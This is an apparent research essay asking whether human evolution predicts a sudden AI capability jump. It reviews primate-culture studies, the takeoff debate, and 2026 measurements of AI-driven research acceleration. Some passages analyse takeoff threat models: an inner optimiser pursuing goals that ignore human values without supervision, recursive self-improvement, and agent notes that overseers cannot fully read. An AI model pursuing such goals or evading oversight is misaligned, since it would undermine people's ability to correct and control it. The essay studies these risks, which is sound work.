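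Selection effects also weaken one of Yudkowsky's arguments. He thinks if intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, humans should have close rivals by now. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from evolving, by driving them extinct or taking the role they would have filled. Civilisations would then usually have no rivals, even if intelligence were easy to evolve.

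The conclusions about speed and motives are less affected by the fact that observers must come from a lineage that became intelligent. Such a lineage need not have become intelligent quickly or stopped pursuing genetic fitness. Observers would be bound to find these features in their own history only if lineages that developed gradually or kept pursuing fitness rarely became intelligent enough to ask such questions.

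### What the human case can and cannot supply

A single case can prove that something is possible, however unlikely that case was. Evolution has no foresight, yet it produced human brains, which proves that such a process can produce a physical system that does mathematics.

One case can also refute a universal claim. For example, some evolutionary biologists choose not to have children, so it is false that a mind always adopts the goal it was selected for once it understands how it was selected.

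An analogy can suggest hypotheses to test. *Mary Brenda Hesse*, a British Academy memoir, notes that Hesse emphasised this use of the neutral analogy. Franklin ended his comparison of lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." The late surge in the complexity of stone tools suggests testing whether AI systems' abilities grow faster when each generation can leave notes and tools for the next. Such hypotheses can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and searched the spectrum for harmonics, but quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way.

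When nobody knows the mechanism, a past case can also provide a rough starting estimate. Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that this was enough reason to see what else the idea could explain. Similarly, someone with no theory of how learning systems improve could take the uneven hominin record as some reason to expect uneven progress in AI. They should be ready to abandon this estimate when they learn more about AI itself.

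Human evolution alone can't be used to estimate how fast AI will develop. Stone tools show roughly when hominin techniques began to improve faster, but we can't work out from them how many hominin generations correspond to one AI training run.

We can't use evolution to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because estimates of the computation needed to simulate it are compatible with almost any date. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brains within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would cut the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

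Human evolution also cannot provide a probability that AI will end up with the wrong goals. Only one lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence, and although it stopped pursuing genetic fitness, one case out of one does not imply a 100 per cent chance for AI.

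## What made humans more capable than other apes

Pope's argument that human evolution is no evidence about AI depends on his claim that humans became more capable than other apes because they began to pass on far more of what they learned. Anthropologists and psychologists have also proposed larger brains, better food, language and closer cooperation as causes. These probably reinforced one another, so it is hard to tell which came first or how much each contributed.

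### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* Some tests were physical, such as finding a hidden reward. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children, who were two and a half years old, did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests. They did far better than either ape on the social tests.

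This suggests that humans don't start life with a much better grasp of the physical world than other apes do, but get ahead by learning from other people. However, the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were about two and a half and their brains were still developing. Human physical reasoning might surpass that of apes later, even without much help from culture. Humans also ran the social tests, and the children may have done better because the testers were their own species.

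Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys' scores were largely comparable to those of apes, although their brains are much smaller. Either brain size makes little difference to problems like these, or the problems are too easy to show what a bigger brain can do. If the problems are too easy, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence of how much brain size matters.

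The difference may instead lie in what each species can think about. In *Of apes & men*, Povinelli (2004) argued that humans form ideas about things nobody can observe, such as forces and beliefs, while chimpanzees form ideas only about what they can sense. In one of his experiments, a chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with one over her mouth. Two-year-old children chose the person who could see them, but the chimpanzees did not. Povinelli acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether chimpanzees understand what others see. If he is right, good social learning may be a result of the human advantage rather than its source, since someone who can guess what a toolmaker is trying to do will learn more from watching.

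Social learning may make a species better at solving problems alone. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans of both species kept in similar conditions and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. We would expect this if learning from others had favoured the evolution of better brains in general over many generations, though the two species may differ in other relevant ways.

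### Brains, food and fire

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. More neurons could help an animal remember more and plan further ahead. But brain size alone doesn't explain the timing. Stone tools became much more complex only during the second period of brain growth, after about 700,000 years ago, and farming, writing and industry came after brain growth had ended.

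Brains can also improve without growing. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit's reply to Pope, suggests that the earliest *Homo sapiens* had large brains that worked poorly by modern standards, and that selection reorganised them over the next 250,000 years. Fossil skulls preserve the outer shape of a brain but not its wiring, so they can hardly confirm this or rule it out.

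Large brains need a lot of energy. The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that hominins could support large brains because richer food allowed their guts to shrink. Hominin guts had become smaller by about 1.8 million years ago, close to the first period of brain growth. Key gives culture a larger part in this account. Better tools and hunting methods brought in richer food, which supported larger brains, which allowed hominins to devise better methods.

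Cooking makes more of the energy in food available, but the convincing evidence Key cites for it goes back only about 780,000 years. Cooking could therefore have supported the second period of growth, but it explains the first only if hominins cooked long before they left clear traces. Stone tools may have provided some of the same benefit earlier, because meat and plants need much less chewing once cut or pounded.

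Better food would explain how hominins got enough energy for larger brains, but not why larger brains helped them leave more descendants. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares two explanations in which brain growth reinforces itself. In one, individuals compete to outwit each other, so each gain in cleverness makes further cleverness more valuable. In the other, a growing stock of useful knowledge favours brains that can learn more of it, and those brains add to the stock.

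### Learning what one could not invent

Some researchers think only humans can copy a method they could not have worked out for themselves. Under their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, a young chimpanzee that takes up nut-cracking reinvents the technique rather than copying it, though watching others may draw its attention to the nuts and stones. Captive apes sometimes invent nut-cracking without having seen it done. If all ape traditions worked this way, none could get beyond what a single ape could invent.

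One experiment with wild chimpanzees counts against this. Researchers gave a group that didn't crack nuts everything it needed to do so, including nuts that were already open. In more than a year, none of the roughly 20 chimpanzees that visited the site learned how, though they may not have wanted the nuts.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can copy a skill they fail to invent. They gave a puzzle box to two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer shut. About 75 balls lay nearby. In three months no chimpanzee solved it, although each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts inside.

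The researchers then trained one female in each group and ran 39 two-hour sessions with her present. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the method. All fourteen had watched someone succeed at least nine times, and the order in which they learned fitted a model of social learning far better than one of individual discovery.

Three months of failure doesn't prove that no chimpanzee could ever have invented the method. Watching others succeed also didn't guarantee learning. A chimpanzee named Rachel learned after seeing nine successes, but another, Renate, saw 406 and never learned. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn a harder skill, making and using stone flakes, across six social-learning conditions.

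Bumblebees can also learn from each other what they seem unable to invent alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. After foraging alongside a trained bee, 5 of 15 untrained bees learned to open the box.

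Bumblebees can also learn things they can't invent, so this ability can't be enough to explain human success. In both box experiments, however, people designed the trick and trained the first animal, so the results don't show how often bees or chimpanzees make such discoveries themselves, or whether they would improve on them.

### Traditions that stop improving

Some animal traditions seem to improve over generations. When people moved bighorn sheep to new ranges, the sheep didn't migrate at first. Over decades they began to follow fresh grass up the mountains in spring, and *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that they became steadily better at it.

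Wild chimpanzees may also build on older techniques. In the Congo region, they dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for the termites with a plant stem they have frayed at one end to make a brush. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* reports that the anthropologist Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared behaviour and genes at 35 sites across Africa. Distant populations that shared such toolsets tended to have genetic links from past migration, and the links were strongest for the most complex techniques. Females move to new groups when they mature, so they may have brought the techniques with them. Genes can't show who learned what from whom, but the pattern would be surprising if each group had invented its toolsets independently.

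In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity* (2024), Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that chimpanzee culture stayed at an early stage because groups had limited contact, while members of the genus *Homo* moved between groups more often and came to depend on exchanging techniques. Isolation may even reverse progress. People in Tasmania lost complex tools, possibly because of changes in their population, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

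If other animals can accumulate culture, accumulation alone can't be what sets humans apart. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human and animal cultures with epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical marks that affect how genes work, and with parental effects, such as the conditions a mother provides before birth. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to human culture. A new leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and ants have done this for so long that their fungus now differs genetically from the wild kind.

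In other animals, however, this kind of accumulation eventually stops. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Thomas Morgan suggests that people keep accumulating because they can put goals inside other goals. For example, making his sons' breakfast involves getting out the pots, adding the ingredients in the right order and watching the temperature, and each of these has its own steps. Other animals may struggle to imagine such long sequences, so they can't build on them.

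The Conversation illustrates the limit with an imaginary group of chimpanzees that keep finding better stones for cracking nuts until they have the best stone a fist can swing. To do better, one of them would have to think of tying the stone to a stick, an idea that could also improve tools for cutting and throwing. Researchers have not yet worked out how to measure open-endedness, and human culture may have limits too.

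Morgan and Feldman agree with Pope that animal traditions stop improving, but they give a different reason. Pope attributes the limit to how much each generation can pass on, and told his critics that other animals already pass on as much as they can. Morgan and Feldman propose that the limit is what animals can think of. If they are right, being able to pass on more would have done little for an ape that had run out of improvements to make, and hominins would first have needed a better way of thinking.

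### When tools outran their makers

Paige and Perreault found that stone tools were not clearly too complex for one person to invent until about 600,000 years ago. According to Arizona State University, hominins of the same broad period also kept hearths and fixed stone blades to handles. The true date for the tools could be earlier, because Paige and Perreault based their estimate of what one person can invent partly on modern beginners, who have grown up around tools and may be better inventors than early hominins were.

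Hominins may have passed on toolmaking reliably long before that. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined the dates of sites from the Oldowan, an early African tradition of simple flaked tools. They found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. If each generation learned it from the last, hominins kept the skill for more than a million years while barely improving it, and reliable transmission would not have been enough to start the surge. But the tools were simple enough that hominins could have lost the skill briefly and reinvented it.

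Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to date changes in teaching. They took 103 cultural traits, including flaked stones, burials and bows, and scored the ways a learner could have acquired each one. They estimate that teachers could combine explanation with demonstration by at least 600,000 years ago, and that this became the main method about 300,000 years ago. Teaching in separate modules became the main pattern only after about 75,000 years ago. They acknowledge that the scores depend on modern archaeologists' judgement of what is hard to learn. If the scores are roughly right, teaching changed in several steps over hundreds of thousands of years.

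Language would have made many of these steps easier. Key describes an experiment in which teaching, especially with words, helped people pass on stone toolmaking skills. Making handaxes also activates brain regions used for language, so the two abilities may have evolved together. But speech leaves no direct traces, and estimates of its age vary widely. Key suggests that *Homo erectus* may have needed language to make the first handaxes, about 1.75 million years ago, while Colagè and d'Errico place the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

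Teaching also requires people who are willing to help each other. Some psychologists think the crucial human ability is shared intentionality, which means pursuing a goal together, with each person aware that the others share it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* connects the first cumulative culture with tools such as stone-tipped spears, whose makers had to prepare several parts and join them. Few people could learn this by watching alone. Shared intentionality would also have helped people hunt together, but we can't tell from the tools whether cooperation led to better teaching or the other way round.

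### Kulveit's objections to Pope

Kulveit calls Pope's version of human history something between "speculative" and "wrong". He lists many ways besides genes in which animals pass on information, including imitation, beaver dams and inherited microbes. Because passing on information is so useful, evolution has repeatedly found ways to do it. Kulveit therefore finds it surprising that just passing on more information should have offered an enormous gain, and that only humans took it.

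His main example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. About 10 per cent of neurons in two areas of the monkey brain are mirror neurons, and he infers that monkeys have a high-capacity channel for imitation. The neuroscience doesn't fully support this inference. Mirror neurons mostly link an action the monkey sees to one it can already perform, and macaques, in which researchers discovered them, rarely copy new techniques. Studies of people suggest that the corresponding brain areas help with copying movements but contribute much less to understanding what the movements are for. The share of mirror neurons also doesn't measure how much an animal learns.

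Renate's 406 observations show that an ape may learn little from a lot of watching. Her case still fits Kulveit's broader point, because it suggests that something other than access to information limited her.

Jacob Cannell replied to Kulveit that without symbolic language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. A beaver that inherits a pond doesn't inherit an explanation of how water flows. Cannell thinks civilisation began when people passed on more new knowledge than was lost with each death.

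Kulveit answered that language is a different kind of innovation from passing on more data. He compared it to plugging modems into old telephone wires, which let the same wires carry far more data. He added that people have taught apes sign language, so ape brains must be general enough to use it. But those apes learned individual signs and showed little evidence of grammar, which weakens his argument.

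He also warns against assuming that the unusual traits of modern humans caused their success. Children learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but by Kulveit's rough estimate, people have evolved for ten thousand generations in conditions shaped by culture, and those conditions would have favoured good learners. Similarly, Chihuahuas are more loyal and less dangerous than wolves because people bred them that way, not because their wild ancestors were unusually loyal. Herrmann's results are open to the same objection, since children's social skills could be a product of culture and not its origin.

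Key finds the same problem in the fossils. By 1.42 million years ago, *Homo erectus* had a small projection on one hand bone that steadies the grip on large tools. Hominins may have needed this projection before they could make handaxes, or it may have evolved because they were already using handaxes.

Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution as a second search process. An idea spreads if each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. Once ideas crossed that threshold, many people could try out variants at the same time and keep using the best ones after their inventors died. Humans could then have discovered fire, trade and better ways of communicating through this process.

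In a toy model, he imagines a world where an ape that repeats exactly the right 128 bits, about as much information as 16 typed characters, casts a spell that raises its fitness by 50 per cent. Apes in this world could pass on 128 bits for millions of years without finding the right ones. Once an ape found them, the spell would spread quickly. If spell-casters had 1.5 times as many children as other apes and taught them all the spell, they would grow from one in 500,000 to half the population in about 32 generations.

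The model shows that a sudden change need not come from wider transmission, but it doesn't show that one small discovery set off human culture. There are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> strings of 128 bits, so apes trying them at random would almost certainly never find the right one. A realistic discovery would have to be much simpler or have intermediate steps that were themselves useful, which would make the change more gradual. Kulveit concludes only that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to satisfy the first condition of Pope's argument.

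### How sudden each explanation would make the rise

| Explanation | Likely pace | Dependence on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Larger brains with more neurons | Gradual, because genes change slowly | High for the pace of growth, perhaps low for the benefit of more neurons |
| Richer food and cooking | Gradual, as guts, teeth and brains adapted | High |
| Cooperation | Gradual, as social life and temperament changed | Moderate |
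| Better social learning | Gradual at first, then steeper as losses between generations became small | Moderate, because knowledge dies with each brain |
| Language | Gradual if it grew piece by piece, sudden if a late piece such as grammar made the rest far more useful | High for speech, low for a shared code |
| A threshold in cumulative culture | Sudden by archaeological standards | Moderate, because each newborn starts again |
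| Open-ended thinking | Gradual if people slowly came to manage longer sequences, sudden if one new ability removed the limit | Low |
| One small discovery | Sudden and hard to predict | Low |

A simple model shows how a threshold in cumulative culture could work. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and keeps a fraction *r* of what it received. The total levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is 2 if people keep half, 10 if they keep 90 per cent, and 100 if they keep 99 per cent. If they lose nothing, it never stops growing. Near this threshold, a small improvement in teaching or memory greatly increases how much knowledge accumulates.

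The rise in knowledge could look sudden or gradual, depending on how fast *r* changed. A group that starts from nothing and keeps 99 per cent of its knowledge each generation needs about 230 generations to reach 90 units. That is about 5,000 years, too short to be visible in most of the stone-tool record. But if *r* rose slowly over several hundred thousand years, knowledge would have grown throughout that period, most steeply towards the end.

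The model also assumes that people never run out of things to add. If Morgan and Feldman are right, other apes do run out, and perfect memory would only help them preserve the best simple tools they can come up with, such as a handheld stone for pounding.

Culture almost certainly explains most of the rise in human capability since farming began, because brains haven't grown in that time and natural selection has had few generations to reorganize them. The evidence is much less clear on what made such a culture possible. When tools first became too complex for one person to invent, brains were also growing, and language and cooperation may have been changing too. One can therefore reasonably accept Pope's explanation of why human progress became so fast but doubt his explanation of how it began.

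## Whether AI capabilities could jump as human capabilities did

Natural selection did little to favour technological skill for most of the history of apes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that, for this reason, AI progress should be much smoother than human progress was.

### A skill that selection neglected

A chimpanzee's success depends on finding food, avoiding predators and getting along with its group, and very little on designing tools or on how much knowledge the group hands down. Christiano therefore thinks that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science or culture, but that selection didn't favor these changes because they were of little use to the animals of the time. Once hominins lived in conditions that rewarded these skills, such changes could spread quickly. Humans and chimpanzees differ much less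 at the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to make the simple improvements as they go. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then already do much of the work a human-level one could do. He also expects someone to build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and thinks even that version would transform the economy. His "slow" takeoff is still very fast. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At present rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

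One could object that selection always favours fitness, and that technology has greatly increased human fitness. Christiano answers that selection can't favour a skill because it will help an animal's distant descendants. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge, even when their group gains enormously.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, compared this to his own studies. If he spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra, the mathematics he already knows lets him learn it quickly. A graph of his skill at algebra would show a leap that a graph of his skill at physics would not. He thinks human technology leapt for a similar reason, because natural selection had been improving other abilities that then let humans develop technology quickly.

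This argument depends less on biological details than Pope's. It works whether the neglected skill was teaching, language or cooperation, so Kulveit's doubts about how human culture began weaken it only slightly.

### Would developers find the easy improvements early?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The other is that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second 30 per cent.

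He considered three reasons why other animals have so little culture. He gave a 40 per cent probability to the first, that culture is of little use until an animal is good at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, the skill passes through about twice as many learners before someone gets it wrong. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, and something similar might happen in AI. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still rise gradually.

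Ngo gave 45 per cent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection was bad at favouring culture. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and speakers may deceive their listeners. But Ngo pointed out that other kinds of helping face similar obstacles and evolved anyway, often starting among relatives. He gave the remaining 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are complicated and take a long time to evolve.

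To separate these explanations, Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

Another commenter multiplied Ngo's two figures, got 15 per cent, and asked why he wasn't 85 per cent confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo, who had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, answered that the further he went into the details, the less sure he became that they were arguing about the right thing. Shah also thought the second claim was stronger than Christiano needed. He would expect smooth progress even if developers often miss improvements, as long as they keep judging AIs by how useful they are.

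Ngo was more worried that developers might overlook a simple change for years while chips got cheaper and models got larger. The gain would then be bigger when someone tried it.

Something like this has since happened. The basic idea behind reasoning models is simple. A model writes out its working at length before it answers, and developers use reinforcement learning to encourage working that leads to correct answers. They had capable language models for several years before they did this on a large scale in 2024, so Ngo was right that such a change could go unused for a while. But capabilities then improved faster for more than two years instead of jumping suddenly, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

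### Whether usefulness requires generality

Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* in September 2021, in a written discussion with Christiano. He thought chimpanzees were nearly useless for technology because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that no animal's ancestors needed, so natural selection could not have prepared a species for each one. Human brains evolved for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting other people, and they happened to be general enough to handle those fields too.

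Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different if developers aim for generality. But he did not think this meant that an AI with nearly human depth would arrive first and do a corresponding share of the work. Systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already covered an enormous range of subjects while being shallower than a chimpanzee in other ways. AI might stay broad and shallow for some time and then deepen quickly.

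AI became widely useful before it could do everything people can, as Christiano expected. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed for broad but shallow systems. They disagree about whether AI will gain the missing depth in small steps that are each useful, and we can't settle that without some idea of what the depth consists of.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that any open-ended progress has three ingredients: generating new variations and passing them on, selecting the better ones, and accumulating the survivors so that later variations can build on them. Natural selection does all this with genes, and scientists do it with ideas. In his view, Pope explains the first ingredient at length and leaves out the other two.

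Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, could also improve without new data, because the rules of chess determine who wins. AI systems can do something similar in mathematics with a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language.

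But mathematicians built their subject without programs to check their proofs. They relied on a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment matters because no program can check an argument about law, military strategy or AI safety the way one can check a proof. It also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

Pope suggested that an AI might advance quickly by seeking out new data. Byrnes objects that this treats experiments as the main limit on what an AI can learn. Some scientists have always got far more from each measurement than others, because they had better ideas about what to measure and what the results meant. He adds that many discoveries need no new measurements, because published papers already contain the data and nobody has analysed it well.

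A sceptic might reply that people don't have much discernment either, since fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy, have made little progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but greatly exaggerated.

An AI that gained all three ingredients could change abruptly because errors also accumulate. Suppose it proposes 100 ideas, of which ten are sound. With poor judgement, it might keep nine of the sound ideas and 27 of the 90 unsound ones, so only a quarter of the ideas it keeps are sound. With better judgement, it might keep nine sound ideas and one unsound one. If each new project depends on ten of the ideas it kept, all ten will be sound in about one project in a million with poor judgement, and in about one in three with better judgement. The AI still needs people to sort its ideas when its judgement is poor, but can go a long way alone once its judgement improves.

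These figures are invented, and they describe a single field. If AI judgement improves in one field after another, starting with those that have automatic checks, overall progress could still be gradual.

### Newer training methods and Pope's conditions

Pope's conditions for AI to repeat the human jump were that an inner optimiser has an objective that ignores human values, has billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and runs without supervision. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the worry as being about an "inner thing" that gains capabilities faster than gradient descent can put them into the AI. Several methods that were rare or weak when Pope wrote in 2023 look more like this than the training he had in mind did.

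A reasoning model may write thousands of words on a problem, trying one approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. The model is searching for an answer, and the training that produced it was also a search. If training adjusts the weights once for every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is 10,000 words long, the model writes ten million words per adjustment. This seems a little like the billion updates a brain makes for each step of natural selection. The rewards have also moved closer to Pope's first condition, since solving an algebra problem or writing a program that passes its tests has nothing to do with human values.

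The resemblance is weaker than it looks from the numbers. What a model works out in one attempt changes its weights only through training. Gradient descent also acts on the reasoning itself, because it raises or lowers the probability of the words the model wrote on the way to its answer. Natural selection could not act directly on anyone's thoughts in this way. Each new attempt also starts from the adjusted weights, whereas a newborn hominin had to learn almost everything again. But if training scores only the final answer, it also strengthens bad reasoning that happened to produce a good answer. And once people are using the model, nothing corrects its reasoning until someone trains it again.

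Memory that lasts between sessions more closely resembles what happened to humans. When Byrnes wrote in early 2025, a model could build on its own conclusions only within one session, or if developers used them in training. An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor, can now save notes that it and its copies can read the next day. This preserves learning that would have disappeared, and Pope explains the human jump by the same kind of change.

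Notes that preserve what AI models learn in use need not speed up AI progress as much as culture sped up human progress. Suppose a company's models do ten times as much computing in use as they did in training, and their notes preserve everything they learn. By Pope's method of counting, total learning would rise elevenfold. He estimates that culture made human progress about 100,000 times faster. Computing is a poor measure of learning, so the comparison is rough, but notes would have to be much more valuable than training to match culture's effect.

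Teams of agents add a kind of culture, because many agents can try different approaches and pass on whatever works. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Gradient descent doesn't directly shape what such a team writes down, because the notes are stored outside the model's weights. People can read or delete the notes, but they can't read everything that 10,000 agents write.

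AI systems that do AI research can improve the process that produces them, whereas apes could not redesign natural selection. Pope himself named AI research as one way a fast takeoff might happen. Human evolution provides no precedent for how fast that would be, so we need measurements of AI to estimate it.

### A steeper line since 2024

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. For each AI, they find the task length at which it has an even chance of success. This "time horizon" measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the AI usually works several times faster.

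The horizon doubles at regular intervals if progress is fast but steady, and at shorter and shorter intervals if progress accelerates. A jump would put one new model far above the trend line. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that regular doubling fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, in which the doublings get closer together until the horizon reaches infinity on a particular date.

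The doubling time has changed since then. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing, but growth had not slowed by November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's new, harder tasks it is now as long as 27 hours. On this measure, AI progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been very fast and fairly steady since.

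The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

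Much of this progress is in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because right answers are easy to verify. A fourth measure did not show the same acceleration, though there was too little early data to be sure.

Models have done less well on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates the newest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", while those from a year ago were clearly below it. This roughly fits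 Byrnes's account, on which progress should be fastest where a program does the selecting and slower where the model has to judge for itself.

### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures about their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

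A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

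The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The agents were also very uneven, succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with companies' internal figures, both at a success rate of 80 per cent. For the best models in September, extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap widened between June and October.

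Some of the gap comes from how METR measures time. Its testers are new to each task, while a researcher's estimate assumes someone who knows the project, so a task that takes an OpenAI employee two hours might take an outsider a day. But this difference could hardly explain a factor of 133. Naam is probably right that ordinary research is much messier than tasks a computer can score, and that benchmark horizons exaggerate how much of it AI can do.

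Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different emphasis, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

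The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. After spending eleven weeks there and interviewing about fifteen employees, a METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The METR team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it.

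Outsiders can't check much of this. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The models that outsiders can use also allow another reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that on public models alone, one could see a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. In his view the unreleased models rule this out, because they continue to climb at the faster rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

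### Faster research and self-sustaining research

A company can double its pace of progress without starting an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the two by tracing a feedback loop through three stages. More capable AI does more research work, which increases research effort, which produces more capable AI. The question is whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Yudkowsky asked the same question with his analogy of a uranium pile.

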